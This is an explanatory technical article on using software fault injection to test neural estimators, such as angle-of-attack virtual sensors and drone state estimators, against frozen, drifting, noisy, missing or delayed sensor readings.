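# Software fault injection as a test of neural estimators with faulty sensor inputs, and how it differs from adversarial robustness testing

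## Faults, neural estimators and the idea of injecting faults on purpose

Fault injection tests a system by deliberately introducing faults and recording how the system responds. In software-implemented fault injection, engineers change data or program state rather than hardware. The method is part of dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably trust the service a computer system delivers. Engineers have used it on railway control computers and fault-tolerant servers, and more recently on neural estimators, which are trained networks that infer a physical quantity, such as an aircraft's speed, from sensor readings. Engineers cannot tell from an estimator's accuracy on clean readings how it will behave when a sensor freezes, drifts, picks up noise, or delivers readings late or not at all.

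### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out the standard vocabulary in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). They define a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

A small aircraft's autopilot might get its angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) from a neural network that uses an accelerometer reading as one of its inputs. A fault occurs if the accelerometer freezes and keeps sending the last value it measured. The network multiplies this stale value by its weights, which produces an error in the form of wrong activations, intermediate values that differ from those the true acceleration would have produced. A failure occurs if the error carries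 through to the output and the autopilot receives a wrong angle.

The chain from fault to failure often stops early. In steady level flight the acceleration hardly changes, so a frozen reading may stay close to the true value for minutes and have no effect until the aircraft turns. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant while it produces no error. The other sensors may also provide enough of the same information to outweigh the bad reading. Many errors never reach a system's output, and fault injection is largely a way to find out how many do not.

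Whether something counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For the accelerometer, the frozen output is a failure caused by another fault, perhaps a cracked solder joint. For the network, that output is an external fault. The wrong angle is the network's failure and an external fault for the autopilot. Here the boundary runs around the estimator, so every sensor fault is external. Avižienis and colleagues use "robustness" for dependability with respect to external faults, and they add that an external fault needs an internal weakness, a vulnerability, to do harm. In an estimator, that weakness might be a training set recorded entirely with healthy sensors and the lack of a check for a signal that has stopped changing.

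They also separate failures that the system signals from failures that it does not. The distinction matters for neural networks because a network with a frozen input keeps producing numbers at its usual rate, and unless someone has added a check, the autopilot has no warning that the numbers are wrong.

### What a neural estimator is for

Engineers call a neural estimator a virtual sensor or soft sensor when it replaces a physical instrument. Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*, describe one that they built at Sandia National Laboratories. Engineers usually measure airflow with an instrument placed in it, such as a pitot tube. The team instead mounted a dense array of piezoelectric sensors on the inner skin of the vehicle and trained a convolutional network to estimate the flow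 speed and angle of attack from the vibrations that turbulent air outside causes there. On held-out data from 16 wind-tunnel runs, the network's estimates of the angle were off by 0.44° on average.

The charge left in a battery cell is a more familiar example. No gauge reads it directly, so battery management systems infer it from voltage, current and temperature. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025) reviews this use among many others. Vehicle position is a third example, though a network may estimate it alongside other tasks. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulated driving agent that uses a single convolutional network for perception, planning and localization (working out where the car is). Its view of the road comes from one forward-facing camera on the hood.

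Fink and colleagues give mostly practical reasons for doing without a physical sensor. Some places are unreachable or too harsh for instruments, and retrofitting a plant is expensive and can mean stopping production. A soft sensor can also replace a broken physical one. In one scheme they describe, the designers split the signals into reliable and unreliable sets, then train a network to predict each unreliable signal from the reliable ones. A large gap between prediction and measurement marks the sensor as faulty.

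That scheme works only while the sensors in the reliable set stay reliable. An estimator replaces dependence on one instrument with dependence on every sensor that feeds the network. Fink and colleagues list this reliance on data quality among the method's drawbacks. The Sandia figure of 0.44° is not evidence about this problem, because it comes from the same test campaign as the training data.

The 0.44° also illustrates a conflict between two uses of "error". Engineers call the difference between an estimate and the true value the estimation error, and it is never quite zero, even with perfect sensors. In dependability, an error is a wrong internal state. An estimator fails when its estimation error exceeds what the autopilot, or any other user of the estimate, can tolerate. Someone has to set that limit, and Avižienis and colleagues concede that recognising a failure can take judgement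 and that people may dispute it.

### Why engineers inject faults, and how they learned to do it in software

The alternative to injecting faults is to wait for them to occur. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer (1997), in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, explain that this works badly because natural errors are infrequent, field conditions vary so much that the statistics are doubtful, and a crash tends to destroy the evidence of its cause. Chen, Narayanan and colleagues (2020), in *TensorFI*, cite the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, which at its strictest level allows ten failures in a billion hours of operation, or one in more than 11,000 years of continuous driving. At that rate, a thousand cars running day and night would take about 11 years to produce one failure. Individual sensors fail far more often, but an engineer could still wait a very long time to see what happens when an accelerometer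 freezes in the middle of a steep turn.

Injecting faults removes the wait for them to occur naturally, but because the experimenter decides how many to inject, the experiment does not show how often they occur in service. Hsueh and colleagues note that injection cannot by itself provide measures such as the mean time between failures. It can provide the share of faults that a system handles correctly, which engineers call coverage.

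Fault injection dates from the 1970s, when experimenters shorted connections on circuit boards and watched the result. By the late 1980s the equipment had become elaborate. Messaline, built at the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, forced wrong signals onto the pins of chips at up to 32 points at once. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden put a two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber and bombarded one processor with heavy ions. They used the other as a reference, so that any disagreement between the two revealed a flipped bit. These physical methods were limited because nobody can choose when an ion arrives or which transistor it hits, and a probe that drives too much current into a pin can damage the chip.

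Software could produce similar effects more cheaply. FIAT, a Carnegie Mellon system of the late 1980s, corrupted the memory images of programs. FERRARI, from the University of Texas at Austin, planted traps in a program. When execution reached a chosen instruction or a timer ran out, the trap called a routine that altered a register or a memory location. Xception, from the University of Coimbra in Portugal, used the debugging and monitoring circuits that many processors already had, so the program under test needed no changes and the experimenter could repeat an injection. In tests with Xception, up to 73 per cent of the faults injected in certain functional units of the processor led to wrong results that no detection mechanism caught.

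Hsueh and colleagues acknowledged that software injection cannot reach every part of a chip, that the injecting code can disturb the program under test, and that the timing of injection is too coarse to follow some very brief faults. In *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003) examined how well software injection substitutes for physical injection by comparing three physical techniques with a software one on the same fault-tolerant computer.

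Other work tested software at its interfaces instead of imitating hardware faults. In the 1990s, the Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon called operating system functions with invalid values, chosen according to the data type each function expected. Some systems crashed completely. The tests did not depend on what might have produced a bad value in real use.

The same approach suits neural estimators. A sensor reading enters the network as a number, so a tester can imitate a frozen accelerometer by overwriting each new reading with an old one. Software can reach all of these inputs, and readings arrive slowly enough relative to the processor's speed that coarse timing matters little. It is harder to tell whether the replacement readings resemble those that a broken accelerometer really sends.

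### Where to inject: inputs, weights or training data

Engineers can corrupt a learned system at its sensor inputs, in its weights and activations, or in the data that trained it.

AVFI, the fault injector that Jha and colleagues built for self-driving cars, can inject faults at the inputs of a driving network. It intercepts each camera image between the simulator and the network, alters the image according to a fault model for that sensor, and passes it on, leaving the network unchanged. AVFI can also add noise to the network's weights or corrupt, delay or drop its commands, and Jha and colleagues classify these faults separately from faults in the sensor data.

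Tools that inject faults into weights and activations mostly address a different problem, in which a particle strike or an ageing chip corrupts the computation. TensorFI copies a network's graph of operations so that each operation in the copy can corrupt its own output by setting it to zero, replacing it with random values or flipping a bit. It then compares the result with that of a golden run, the same computation without a fault. The original tool could inject faults only into activations, and a later version, TensorFI+, added weights, according to *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025). PyTorchFI covers both. Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023) explain in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* that it attaches small callback functions to the layers and overwrites activations as the network computes them, but can change weights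 before the run begins because their values are already known. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) applies PyTorchFI to simulated cars to test how corrupted weights and neurons affect their driving.

Corrupted training data takes longer to cause errors. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) includes poor data, in training or in use, among the root causes of failure. Suppose the reference instrument in a wind tunnel reads two degrees high while engineers record the training set. The network learns this offset and keeps adding it to its estimates even when every sensor is healthy. Avižienis and colleagues would classify this as a development fault because it is present before the system enters service, whereas an accelerometer that freezes in flight has an operational fault.

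The many published results on bit flips in weights and activations do not establish how neural estimators respond to faulty sensor inputs, partly because many of the experiments exclude input faults. Chen and colleagues designed TensorFI on the assumption that the program receives correct inputs, and they put input faults outside its scope. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) make the same assumption in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*.

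The mechanism of harm also differs. Ruospo and colleagues forced single bits in the weights of two image-recognition networks to 0 or 1, with roughly 9,000 faults in each layer. Every fault that seriously changed the output was in the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last bit of the fraction changes it by less than one ten-millionth. Harmful bit flips therefore tend to produce enormous values, which are easy to catch. Ranger, a fault corrector proposed by Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, cuts values back to the range that the network showed on its training data. In one of their examples, a hardware fault changed a car's steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger corrected it to 156.91°. Across their driving networks, Ranger reduced the share of faults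 that corrupted the output from 23.76 to 2.49 per cent.

A frozen accelerometer's readings would probably pass through such a filter unchanged. The sensor might keep reporting 9.8 metres per second squared, a value that was common in the training data. The activations would stay within their ordinary range, so Ranger would not clip them, but the estimated angle could be badly wrong because the aircraft has begun to turn since the reading froze. Range limits might help against a sensor that produces large spikes, which resemble high-order bit flips, but they would do little against a frozen value or a slow drift.

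The faults also differ in duration. TensorFI models faults that vanish if the computer repeats the operation, and the main Ranger experiments allow at most one fault per network run. A frozen sensor, by contrast, sends the same stale value at every step, so running the network again gives the same wrong answer. Even among studies of weight faults, results transfer poorly from one network to another. Ruospo and colleagues warn that each network needs its own analysis and that updating the weights alone could change the result.

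Bad inputs can be accidental or deliberate. Mud from a passing lorry can cover part of a stop sign, and so can a pattern of stickers designed to make a car's vision network misread it. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) mentions an attacker's pattern on a traffic sign in the same passage as a failed camera. Researchers call the attacker's version an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to the input chosen to make the output as wrong as possible within a stated limit, such as the area of the stickers. Avižienis and colleagues call a malicious external fault of this kind an attack. The mud is also an external fault, but it landed on the sign by chance.

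## How a fault-injection experiment on a neural estimator is run

### Faults, activations, readouts and measures

To test how a frozen accelerometer affects an estimator, an engineer has to choose which readings to corrupt, during which flight, what to record and what to calculate from the records. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) call these the set of faults (F), the set of activations (A), the readouts (R) and the measures (M). Activations are the inputs that exercise the system while a fault is present.

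They applied the scheme to Delta-4, a fault-tolerant computer network from a European research project. While four machines exchanged two kinds of message traffic, the team used the Messaline injector to force up to three chip pins at a time to zero or one on a circuit board in one of the machines. They recorded whether each fault produced an error, whether the faulty machine disconnected itself from the network, and whether the others kept working correctly. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or roughly ten weeks in total.

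For a neural estimator, F is a list of sensor faults. Benso and Di Carlo (2011), in *The Art of Fault Injection*, describe a fault by its model, location and time. The model is a rule that turns the correct signal into the one a faulty sensor would give, such as "keep repeating the last value", and the location is a sensor channel. A 30-minute recording at 50 readings a second has 90,000 moments at which a fault could start. With nine channels and seven fault models, that makes 5.67 million possible faults, without counting differences in size or duration. A campaign, meaning a planned series of experiments, can only sample them. Benso and Di Carlo still advise calculating the total, because a tester who treats the number of possible faults as infinite cannot judge how well the sample represents them.

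The activations are manoeuvres in a simulator or recordings of real flights. A frozen accelerometer does little harm in level cruise, so a campaign that used only cruise recordings would make the estimator look more tolerant than it is. Benso and Di Carlo describe the same problem in ordinary software. If a program has two branches of equal size and the test inputs execute only one, about half of 1,000 randomly placed faults will be in code that never runs and will appear harmless. They recommend drawing the inputs from an operational profile, the probability distribution of the system's conditions and inputs in real use.

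The readouts include the estimates, the true values, the corrupted readings and any alarms. The tester uses these to compute measures such as the largest estimation error, the time spent outside the permitted limit, the share of faults that the estimator survives, and the detection delay. For example, *Physics informed transformer with residual analysis* (2026), a study of fault detection for angle-of-attack sensors, reports that a Kalman-filter method found slowly growing faults in 0.18 seconds and a neural network in 0.44 seconds.

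Arlat and colleagues reduced their readouts to yes-or-no statements. For an estimator, these could be "the corrupted reading differed from the correct one", "a monitor raised an alarm" and "the estimation error stayed below 2°". Which statements are true determines the outcome of each run. If the reading never differed, the run did not test tolerance. If the reading differed and the estimation error passed 2° without an alarm, the estimator failed silently.

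### One campaign, step by step

The pseudocode below describes a campaign on recorded or scripted flights.

```
for each flight a:
    golden = run the estimator on a without a fault
    repeat n times:
        f = choose channel, fault model, size, start, duration
        reset filters, network memory and random seed
        for each time step t in a:
            x = readings from the sensor drivers at t
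            if f is active at t:
                x[f.channel] = corrupt(x[f.channel], f, t)
            estimate[t] = network(preprocess(x))
        compare estimate with golden and with the true value
        log a, f, seed, readings, estimates and alarms
```

The golden run separates the effect of the fault from the estimation error already present. Suppose the autopilot tolerates an error of 2° and the golden estimate is 1.5° too high. A fault that raises the estimate by 1° causes a failure, while one that lowers it by 1° reduces the error to 0.5°. Both faults move the estimate equally far from the golden run, so the tester also needs the true value to tell which one caused a failure. If the golden run's own error exceeds 2°, the tester should report that flight separately, because the estimator fails on it even with healthy sensors.

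The two runs can be compared only if the injected fault is the only difference between them. A simulator that adds random noise must use the same seed in both runs so that the noise is identical. Filters and networks with internal memory must start each run from the same state, or what they retain from one run will affect the next.

Next comes the choice of fault. The tester can draw the start time at random or place it deliberately, for example just before a turn. Some outcomes are predictable and need no run at all: freezing a channel that stays constant for the whole fault changes nothing. Benso and Di Carlo encourage testers to skip such faults, provided that they still count them in the final statistics. Leaving them out would make the estimator look more fragile than it is. (They also admit to having made most of the mistakes in their own catalogue.)

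The run should continue for some time after the fault ends, because earlier faulty readings can still affect the estimate. The network in *Robust Synthetic Air Data Estimation via Kalman-Aided Deep Learning Approach* (Bang, Lerro and colleagues, 2026) performed best with a window of 64 successive readings. At 50 readings a second, a faulty reading can stay in that window for about 1.3 seconds after the sensor recovers. In a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each time step to the next, the fault's effect has no such fixed time limit. Arlat and colleagues had the same difficulty with Delta-4. When an experiment ended without a visible failure, the system might have absorbed the error, or the error might still have been present and able to cause a failure later. They suggest preliminary experiments to find a suitable observation time.

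### What changes if the fault enters later

The pseudocode injects the fault between the sensor driver and the preprocessing, where a real sensor fault would enter. It is often easier to alter the readings just before they reach the network, but by then they have usually been calibrated, filtered and normalised, so the same alteration can represent a different fault.

Calibration converts raw sensor output into physical units. An accelerometer with a range of −2 g to +2 g might report whole numbers from 0 to 4,095. If its output line fails and the driver reads 0, calibration converts that to −2 g. A tester who injects the zero after calibration instead simulates a reading of 0 g.

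A severe fault can become harmless if the tester injects it after normalisation instead of before. Bang and colleagues normalise with the common formula z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the reading and μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. For a vertical accelerometer with a mean of 1 g and a standard deviation of 0.2 g, a reading of 0 g becomes z = −5, far outside the range common in training. If the tester writes the zero after normalisation, the network receives z = 0, which corresponds to an ordinary reading of 1 g.

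Filters change the size and duration of a fault. A moving average over ten readings turns a single spike of 5 g into a bump of 0.5 g that lasts for ten readings. Software checks can also turn late data into missing data. In the driving tests of *FaultGene* (2026), the injector delays the timestamps of sensor data, and the perception software treats any frame that arrives later than its tolerance allows as missing. A tester who delayed the frames after that check would give the network old images that it would never receive in operation.

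Some network inputs also depend on each other. If an estimator uses both air pressure and its rate of change, a frozen pressure sensor holds the pressure constant and sends the rate to zero. If the experiment overwrites only the pressure at the network's input, the rate still varies, a combination that no frozen sensor could produce. Injecting the fault this late also bypasses any upstream range checks and fault monitors, so the experiment no longer tests them.

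Faults can also be injected after the network. Bang and colleagues pass their network's estimates to a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the aircraft's state from a model of its motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. They added outliers to randomly selected measurements and introduced delays of about three seconds. Since the filter's "measurements" are the network's estimates, the faults seem to have entered after the network. The filter reduced the root-mean-square estimation error for the angle of attack from 0.895° to 0.815°. This is evidence about how well the filter corrects bad estimates, but it does not show how the network responds to a faulty sensor.

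In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) corrupted the description of nearby traffic that a simulated car's perception system passes to its controller, so that the results would not depend on a particular sensor or network. Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles and delayed information all raised the odds of a collision. A slow linear drift reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle without a statistically significant rise in collisions. Such experiments can help engineers decide how large an estimation error should count as a failure.

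### Finding defects and forecasting behaviour

Arlat and colleagues distinguish fault removal, which looks for defects in the mechanisms that should tolerate faults, from fault forecasting, which estimates how well those mechanisms will work in service. The Delta-4 campaign served both purposes. Failures during the experiments helped the team debug the communication software, and between two releases on the same hardware the share of errors that the system tolerated rose from 85.02 to 90.32 per cent. The team then used the percentages in a model of the whole system's reliability.

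A single failure is enough to find a defect, however rarely the fault that triggers it occurs. If preprocessing code divides by the time since the last reading and crashes when two readings have the same timestamp, injecting one duplicate timestamp exposes the bug. The engineer will fix it even if duplicates occur only once in ten years. The fault still has to be possible, or the repair is wasted effort.

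A forecast of how an estimator will perform in service depends heavily on how often each fault occurs. Suppose an estimator survives 90 per cent of freezes and 20 per cent of zero outputs. A campaign with equal numbers of each gives an average survival rate of 55 per cent. If 95 per cent of the faults in service are freezes and the rest are zero outputs, the rate will be 86.5 per cent. Both figures come from the same experiments, weighted differently. Forecasting therefore requires representativeness, a close match between injected and real faults in form, size, timing and relative frequency. Arlat and colleagues recommend sampling both the faults and the activations from those expected in operation, to minimise bias.

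Benso and Di Carlo make the same practical distinction between selecting faults at random to rate a system's behaviour and picking them by hand to reveal design flaws. They complain that testers of digital hardware often choose the single bit flip because it is the easiest fault to inject. People testing sensor faults may be similarly tempted, since simulating a zero output or added noise takes one line of code, whereas simulating a realistic drift requires some knowledge of how the sensor ages.

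### The Smart-ADAHRS experiments

In *Sensitivity Analysis of a Neural Network based Avionic System* (2018), Brandl, Battipede and colleagues injected sensor faults into a simulation of Smart-ADAHRS, which estimates the angle of attack and the sideslip angle without the usual external vanes. Smart-ADAHRS first computes a rough angle of attack, α_in, with a linear formula. A small neural network then estimates the correction Δα, and the final estimate is α = α_in + Δα. Earlier versions of the network had one or two hidden layers and 10 to 30 neurons.

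The network has nine inputs: the rough angle α_in, the impact pressure of the oncoming air, the rate of change of that pressure, the pitch rate, the pitch angle, the roll angle, the longitudinal and normal load factors (acceleration in units of g), and the aircraft's downward velocity. Most of these come from inertial and pressure sensors. Satellite navigation data also contributes, through a Kalman filter that combines it with the inertial measurements.

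Brandl and colleagues simulated this chain. Each inertial or pressure sensor had a probe, conditioning electronics and an analogue-to-digital converter, with its own bias, noise and sensitivity to temperature. To make the noise realistic, they recorded a real sensor unit at rest for two hours and fitted a statistical model to its output. They built a second noise model from flight-test recordings, which also included engine and propeller vibration. For the satellite receiver, they simulated a satellite constellation and atmospheric delays. They chose the simplest way to combine satellite and inertial data, reasoning that a better design could only improve the results.

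They trained and tested the network on simulated steps of the elevator, ailerons and rudder, as well as glides, stalls and steady flight. During the fault tests, they injected the following sequence:

| Time | Injected fault |
|---|---|
| 16–46 s | Satellite receiver loses its signal lock, leaving no satellites in view |
| From 50 s | Accelerometers grow steadily hotter |
| 60–90 s | Receiver loses some of its satellites |
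| 100–130 s | Receiver's Kalman filter stops updating |
| 150 s | Accelerometers output zero |

The heating overlaps with later satellite faults to make the test harsher. Of the 36 simulations, 18 used only the sensors' background noise and 18 used the noise from flight.

The satellite faults had no visible effect on the estimated angle. Brandl and colleagues explain that the Kalman filter kept running on inertial measurements alone, which was enough for the length of each outage. The choice of inputs must have helped too. In one test of the receiver alone, stopping its filter produced a position error of 197 metres, but the network does not take position as an input. The result therefore depends as much on the filter in front of the network as on the network itself, and Brandl and colleagues call good sensor fusion the cornerstone of this kind of equipment.

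Of the faults in the sequence, only the zero output from the accelerometers clearly spoiled the estimate. The estimation error reached 5.4° with background noise and 4.5° with flight noise, which Brandl and colleagues judge unacceptable for such equipment. In the stall manoeuvre, the network's estimate was still better than the rough α_in. Across the simulations, flight noise spread the estimation errors more widely, so the lower figure with flight noise is not evidence that noise helps.

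Heating alone had no noticeable effect in the main sequence. To provoke one, the team ran a separate 100-second simulation in which the temperature rose by 2 °C a second and the accelerometers were a hundred times more sensitive to temperature than before. The estimation error then rose to 5°. The sensors would have been 200 °C hotter by the end of that run, so the test is useful for finding out how the estimator fails, but not for predicting its errors in real use.

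The 36 simulations all repeat one fixed fault schedule, which limits what they can establish. The accelerometers always fail at 150 seconds, and their readings always drop to zero. In level flight the normal load factor should be 1 g, so a persistent zero looks like free fall and a simple check could catch it. The schedule does not include an accelerometer frozen at a plausible last value, or any fault in the gyroscopes or pressure sensors. Brandl and colleagues also assign no probabilities to the faults, so readers cannot calculate from the results what share of real sensor faults Smart-ADAHRS would survive. The study does identify a few weaknesses and some requirements for the sensors that feed the network.

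Related work from 2025 and 2026 has moved towards real flight data but has not filled that gap. Bang and colleagues trained their network on recordings from an ultralight aircraft but injected only two kinds of fault, in chosen stretches of a flight. In *Assessment of Artificial Neural Networks' performance*, Tarascio, De Pasquale and colleagues (2025) compared network types for the same task and found recurrent networks especially robust to sensor noise, a milder problem than a dead sensor. Lima Lopes (2026), at Airbus and LAAS-CNRS, used about 100 hours of flight tests from a single-aisle airliner in *Data Fusion and Data-driven Estimation for Air Data Sensors Fault Diagnosis* to train models that monitor the aircraft's air-data sensors and replace them if necessary. The example fault is an angle-of-attack vane that loses sensitivity as ice forms on it, which is closer to what happens to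 real aircraft than a reading that suddenly drops to zero.

### Replaying a flight and flying one

In open-loop testing, a tester replays a recorded flight, so the estimate has no influence on where the aircraft goes. *Fault Detection and Estimation of Fault Redundant Airspeed using Unscented Kalman Filter* (Janakiraman, Schopferer and de Visser, 2024) reports that Boeing tested the 777's air-data system this way, feeding recorded sensor data through production units and introducing faults at random. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a toolkit that does something similar for cars by adding camera, lidar and radar faults to recorded frames. Replay takes few resources, is exactly repeatable, and includes real sensor noise.

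A replay of recorded flight data cannot include the consequences of a wrong estimate. In PX4, a widely used flight controller for drones, the estimator runs 250 times a second and the controller receives a new estimate in every cycle, according to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025). Suppose a gyroscope freezes while the drone is hovering level. A gust tilts the drone, the gyroscope reports no rotation, and the controller corrects too little. The tilt grows, and the next estimate may be worse. That growing tilt is absent from any recording of a healthy flight, but a closed-loop test includes it because a simulator computes the drone's motion from the controller's commands and generates new sensor readings from that motion. A closed-loop test can also make a fault look milder, since a brief estimation error may end before a heavy aircraft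 responds.

In a closed-loop test, once a fault has pushed the drone off course, its correct sensor readings and estimates differ from those in the golden run. The tester therefore has to measure estimation error against the simulator's true state and use the golden run to compare whole missions. Nascimento and colleagues compared groups of runs statistically, using 8,695 simulations without injected faults and 9,661 with them.

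Khan, Ivaki and Madeira (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience*, ran a closed-loop fault-injection campaign on PX4 with the Gazebo simulator. PX4's estimator is an extended Kalman filter, a classical algorithm with no trained network. They injected seven types of fault into the accelerometer, the gyroscope or both, at four durations, on each of ten missions over a simulated Valencia. This made 840 faulty flights, each with the fault injected 90 seconds after take-off. They also flew each mission once without a fault. All ten of these fault-free (golden) flights completed their missions, compared with only about 120 of the faulty ones.

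The table gives the percentage of missions completed. Each figure covers 40 flights, so 2.5 per cent is a single flight.

| Injected signal | Accelerometer | Gyroscope | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 67.5 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Added noise | 60 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Frozen value | 42.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Random values | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minimum value | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum value | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Random constant | 2.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |

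Accelerometers that output zero spoiled the Smart-ADAHRS estimate, yet the drones coped with that fault better than with any other. One study measured estimation error and the other completed missions, and the drones' sensors recovered after at most 30 seconds. Even so, the contrast suggests that a ranking of faults for one estimator may not hold for another. Small differences in the table are also weak evidence. Extreme readings from both sensors appear less harmful than extreme readings from the gyroscope alone, but the difference is seven flights against one, on the same ten missions.

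Most missions failed even when the fault was short. Drones completed 20 per cent of missions after a two-second fault, 15.2 per cent after five seconds, 11.4 per cent after ten and 10.5 per cent after thirty. Much of the damage happened in the first two seconds, and PX4's failsafe, which abandons the mission when it detects a serious problem, took at least 1.9 seconds to act. Khan and colleagues also assumed that each fault struck all the redundant copies of a sensor at once, so switching to a spare could not help. The completion rates therefore understate how well a drone would do if its sensors failed one at a time.

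The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about fault duration. Khan and colleagues count a mission as failed if the drone crashes or triggers its failsafe. Crashes made up 73 per cent of failures after two-second faults but 34 per cent after thirty-second faults. As a share of all flights, crashes fell from about 58 to 30 per cent. Short faults may often have ended before the failsafe could act, leaving the drone flying on a badly wrong estimate. Longer faults made more missions fail, but they may have been safer for people on the ground.

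## Models of sensor faults and how well they match real ones

Khan and colleagues injected seven types of fault into their simulated drones, including zero outputs and random constants. A sensor fault model generates the faulty readings, and its parameters set the fault's size, start and duration. Whether the results carry over to real drones depends partly on how closely these readings resemble those of a gyroscope that has failed.

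### The basic faults as formulas

Let x(t) be the reading that a healthy sensor would give at time t, y(t) the reading that the faulty one gives, and t₀ the time of the last healthy reading. While a fault lasts, y(t) follows one of these formulas:

| Fault | Faulty reading y(t) | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | x(t) + b | A knock or poor calibration shifts the sensor's zero point |
| Drift | x(t) + r·(t − t₀) | A component ages or warms up |
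| Gain change | g·x(t) | Ice makes a vane less sensitive |
| Added noise | x(t) + n(t), where n(t) is random | Vibration or electrical interference |
| Spike | x(t) + A at a single moment | Software decodes an out-of-range value as an extreme one |
| Stuck value | x(t₀), or a constant c | The sensor's electronics hang |
| Missing data | No reading | A data link or power supply fails |
| Delay | x(t − d) | A processor falls behind, or a clock is wrong |
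| Saturation | x(t), cut off at limits L and U | The motion exceeds the sensor's range |

Suppose an aircraft enters a turn and its normal load factor rises from 1.0 to 1.5 g. The next table shows what an accelerometer would report if, just after the reading at one second, it developed a bias of 0.2 g, started drifting by 0.1 g per second, or got stuck at one value.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
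|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value (g) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| With bias | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| With drift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Stuck | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The biased reading is always 0.2 g too high, while the drifting one goes from 0.1 g to 0.4 g too high. The stuck reading ends 0.5 g too low, but the size of that error depends on the turn, not the fault. At three seconds the biased and drifting sensors both report 1.5 g, so a single reading cannot distinguish them.

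Fault names vary between studies. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduces SensorFault-Bench, a set of tests for networks that predict future values, such as a wind turbine's power output, from past sensor readings. Its "Drift" fault adds a constant offset, which is listed as bias in the table above. Its "LinearDrift" fault does grow with time, but is used only for training networks, not in the scored tests.

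The same formula can also describe different faults, depending on where the tester applies it. Windmann and colleagues inject faults after standardising each channel to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. An accelerometer whose readings average 1 g in the training data would report 0.5 g in level flight if it lost half its sensitivity. If the tester instead halves the standardised signal, level flight still comes out as 1 g, because the standardised value of 1 g is zero, which halving doesn't change. Halving the standardised signal shrinks readings towards their average, while a real loss of sensitivity shrinks them towards zero.

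A network usually needs a number in every input position, so simulating missing data also requires a rule for filling the gaps. Windmann and colleagues fill each gap with the last valid value, a common method in live systems, so the network receives the same flat line as from a stuck sensor. Their two faults differ mainly in scope, because missing data affects all channels at once, while stuck values affect some of them at separate times. A pipeline could also give the network a marker for each missing value. That would help with a gap, but not with a stuck sensor, which keeps delivering plausible readings.

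Real noise is also more complex than the noise in the table. Testers often draw n(t) as independent random numbers, known as white noise. Brandl and colleagues describe two further components, pink and brown noise, in the small accelerometers and gyroscopes they simulated for Smart-ADAHRS. These components vary more slowly. Averaging 100 readings cuts the spread of white noise tenfold but does little to reduce slowly varying noise, so an estimator that works well with injected white noise may still perform poorly with a real sensor. They also reject white noise as a sufficient model of satellite positioning errors. The position error is the error in the measured distances multiplied by a factor that depends on where the satellites are. A 3-metre distance error becomes a 6-metre position error if the factor is 2, and an 18-metre error if the satellites are badly placed and the factor is 6.

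For heat, Brandl and colleagues simulated the rising temperature itself and used the accelerometer's sensitivity to temperature to determine how far the reading moved. This takes more work than choosing a drift rate r, but it bases the size of the fault on a property that an engineer can measure on a real sensor.

### When faults come and go, and when they strike together

A fault model also needs a schedule that specifies when the fault is active. A transient fault disappears without repair, an intermittent one keeps returning, and a permanent one stays until someone fixes it. In a simulation, a switch applies the schedule by selecting the healthy reading x(t) or the faulty reading y(t) at each moment.

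Two fault schedules with the same total fault time can have very different effects. A loose connector that cuts out for 0.1 seconds every two seconds is faulty 5 per cent of the time, and so is one that cuts out for three seconds once a minute. At 50 readings a second, the network built by Bang and colleagues would use the last 64 readings. The short dropouts would never affect more than five of these, but the long one would affect all of them for about 1.7 seconds, leaving the network no healthy data from that sensor.

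Several sensors can also fail together from a shared cause. If an equipment bay overheats by ΔT(t) degrees, each sensor i in it may report xᵢ(t) + kᵢ·ΔT(t) instead of xᵢ(t), where kᵢ is its sensitivity to temperature. Aircraft often carry three copies of an important sensor and use the middle reading, which protects against one bad copy. But if heat raises all three readings by 2°, the middle one is also 2° too high.

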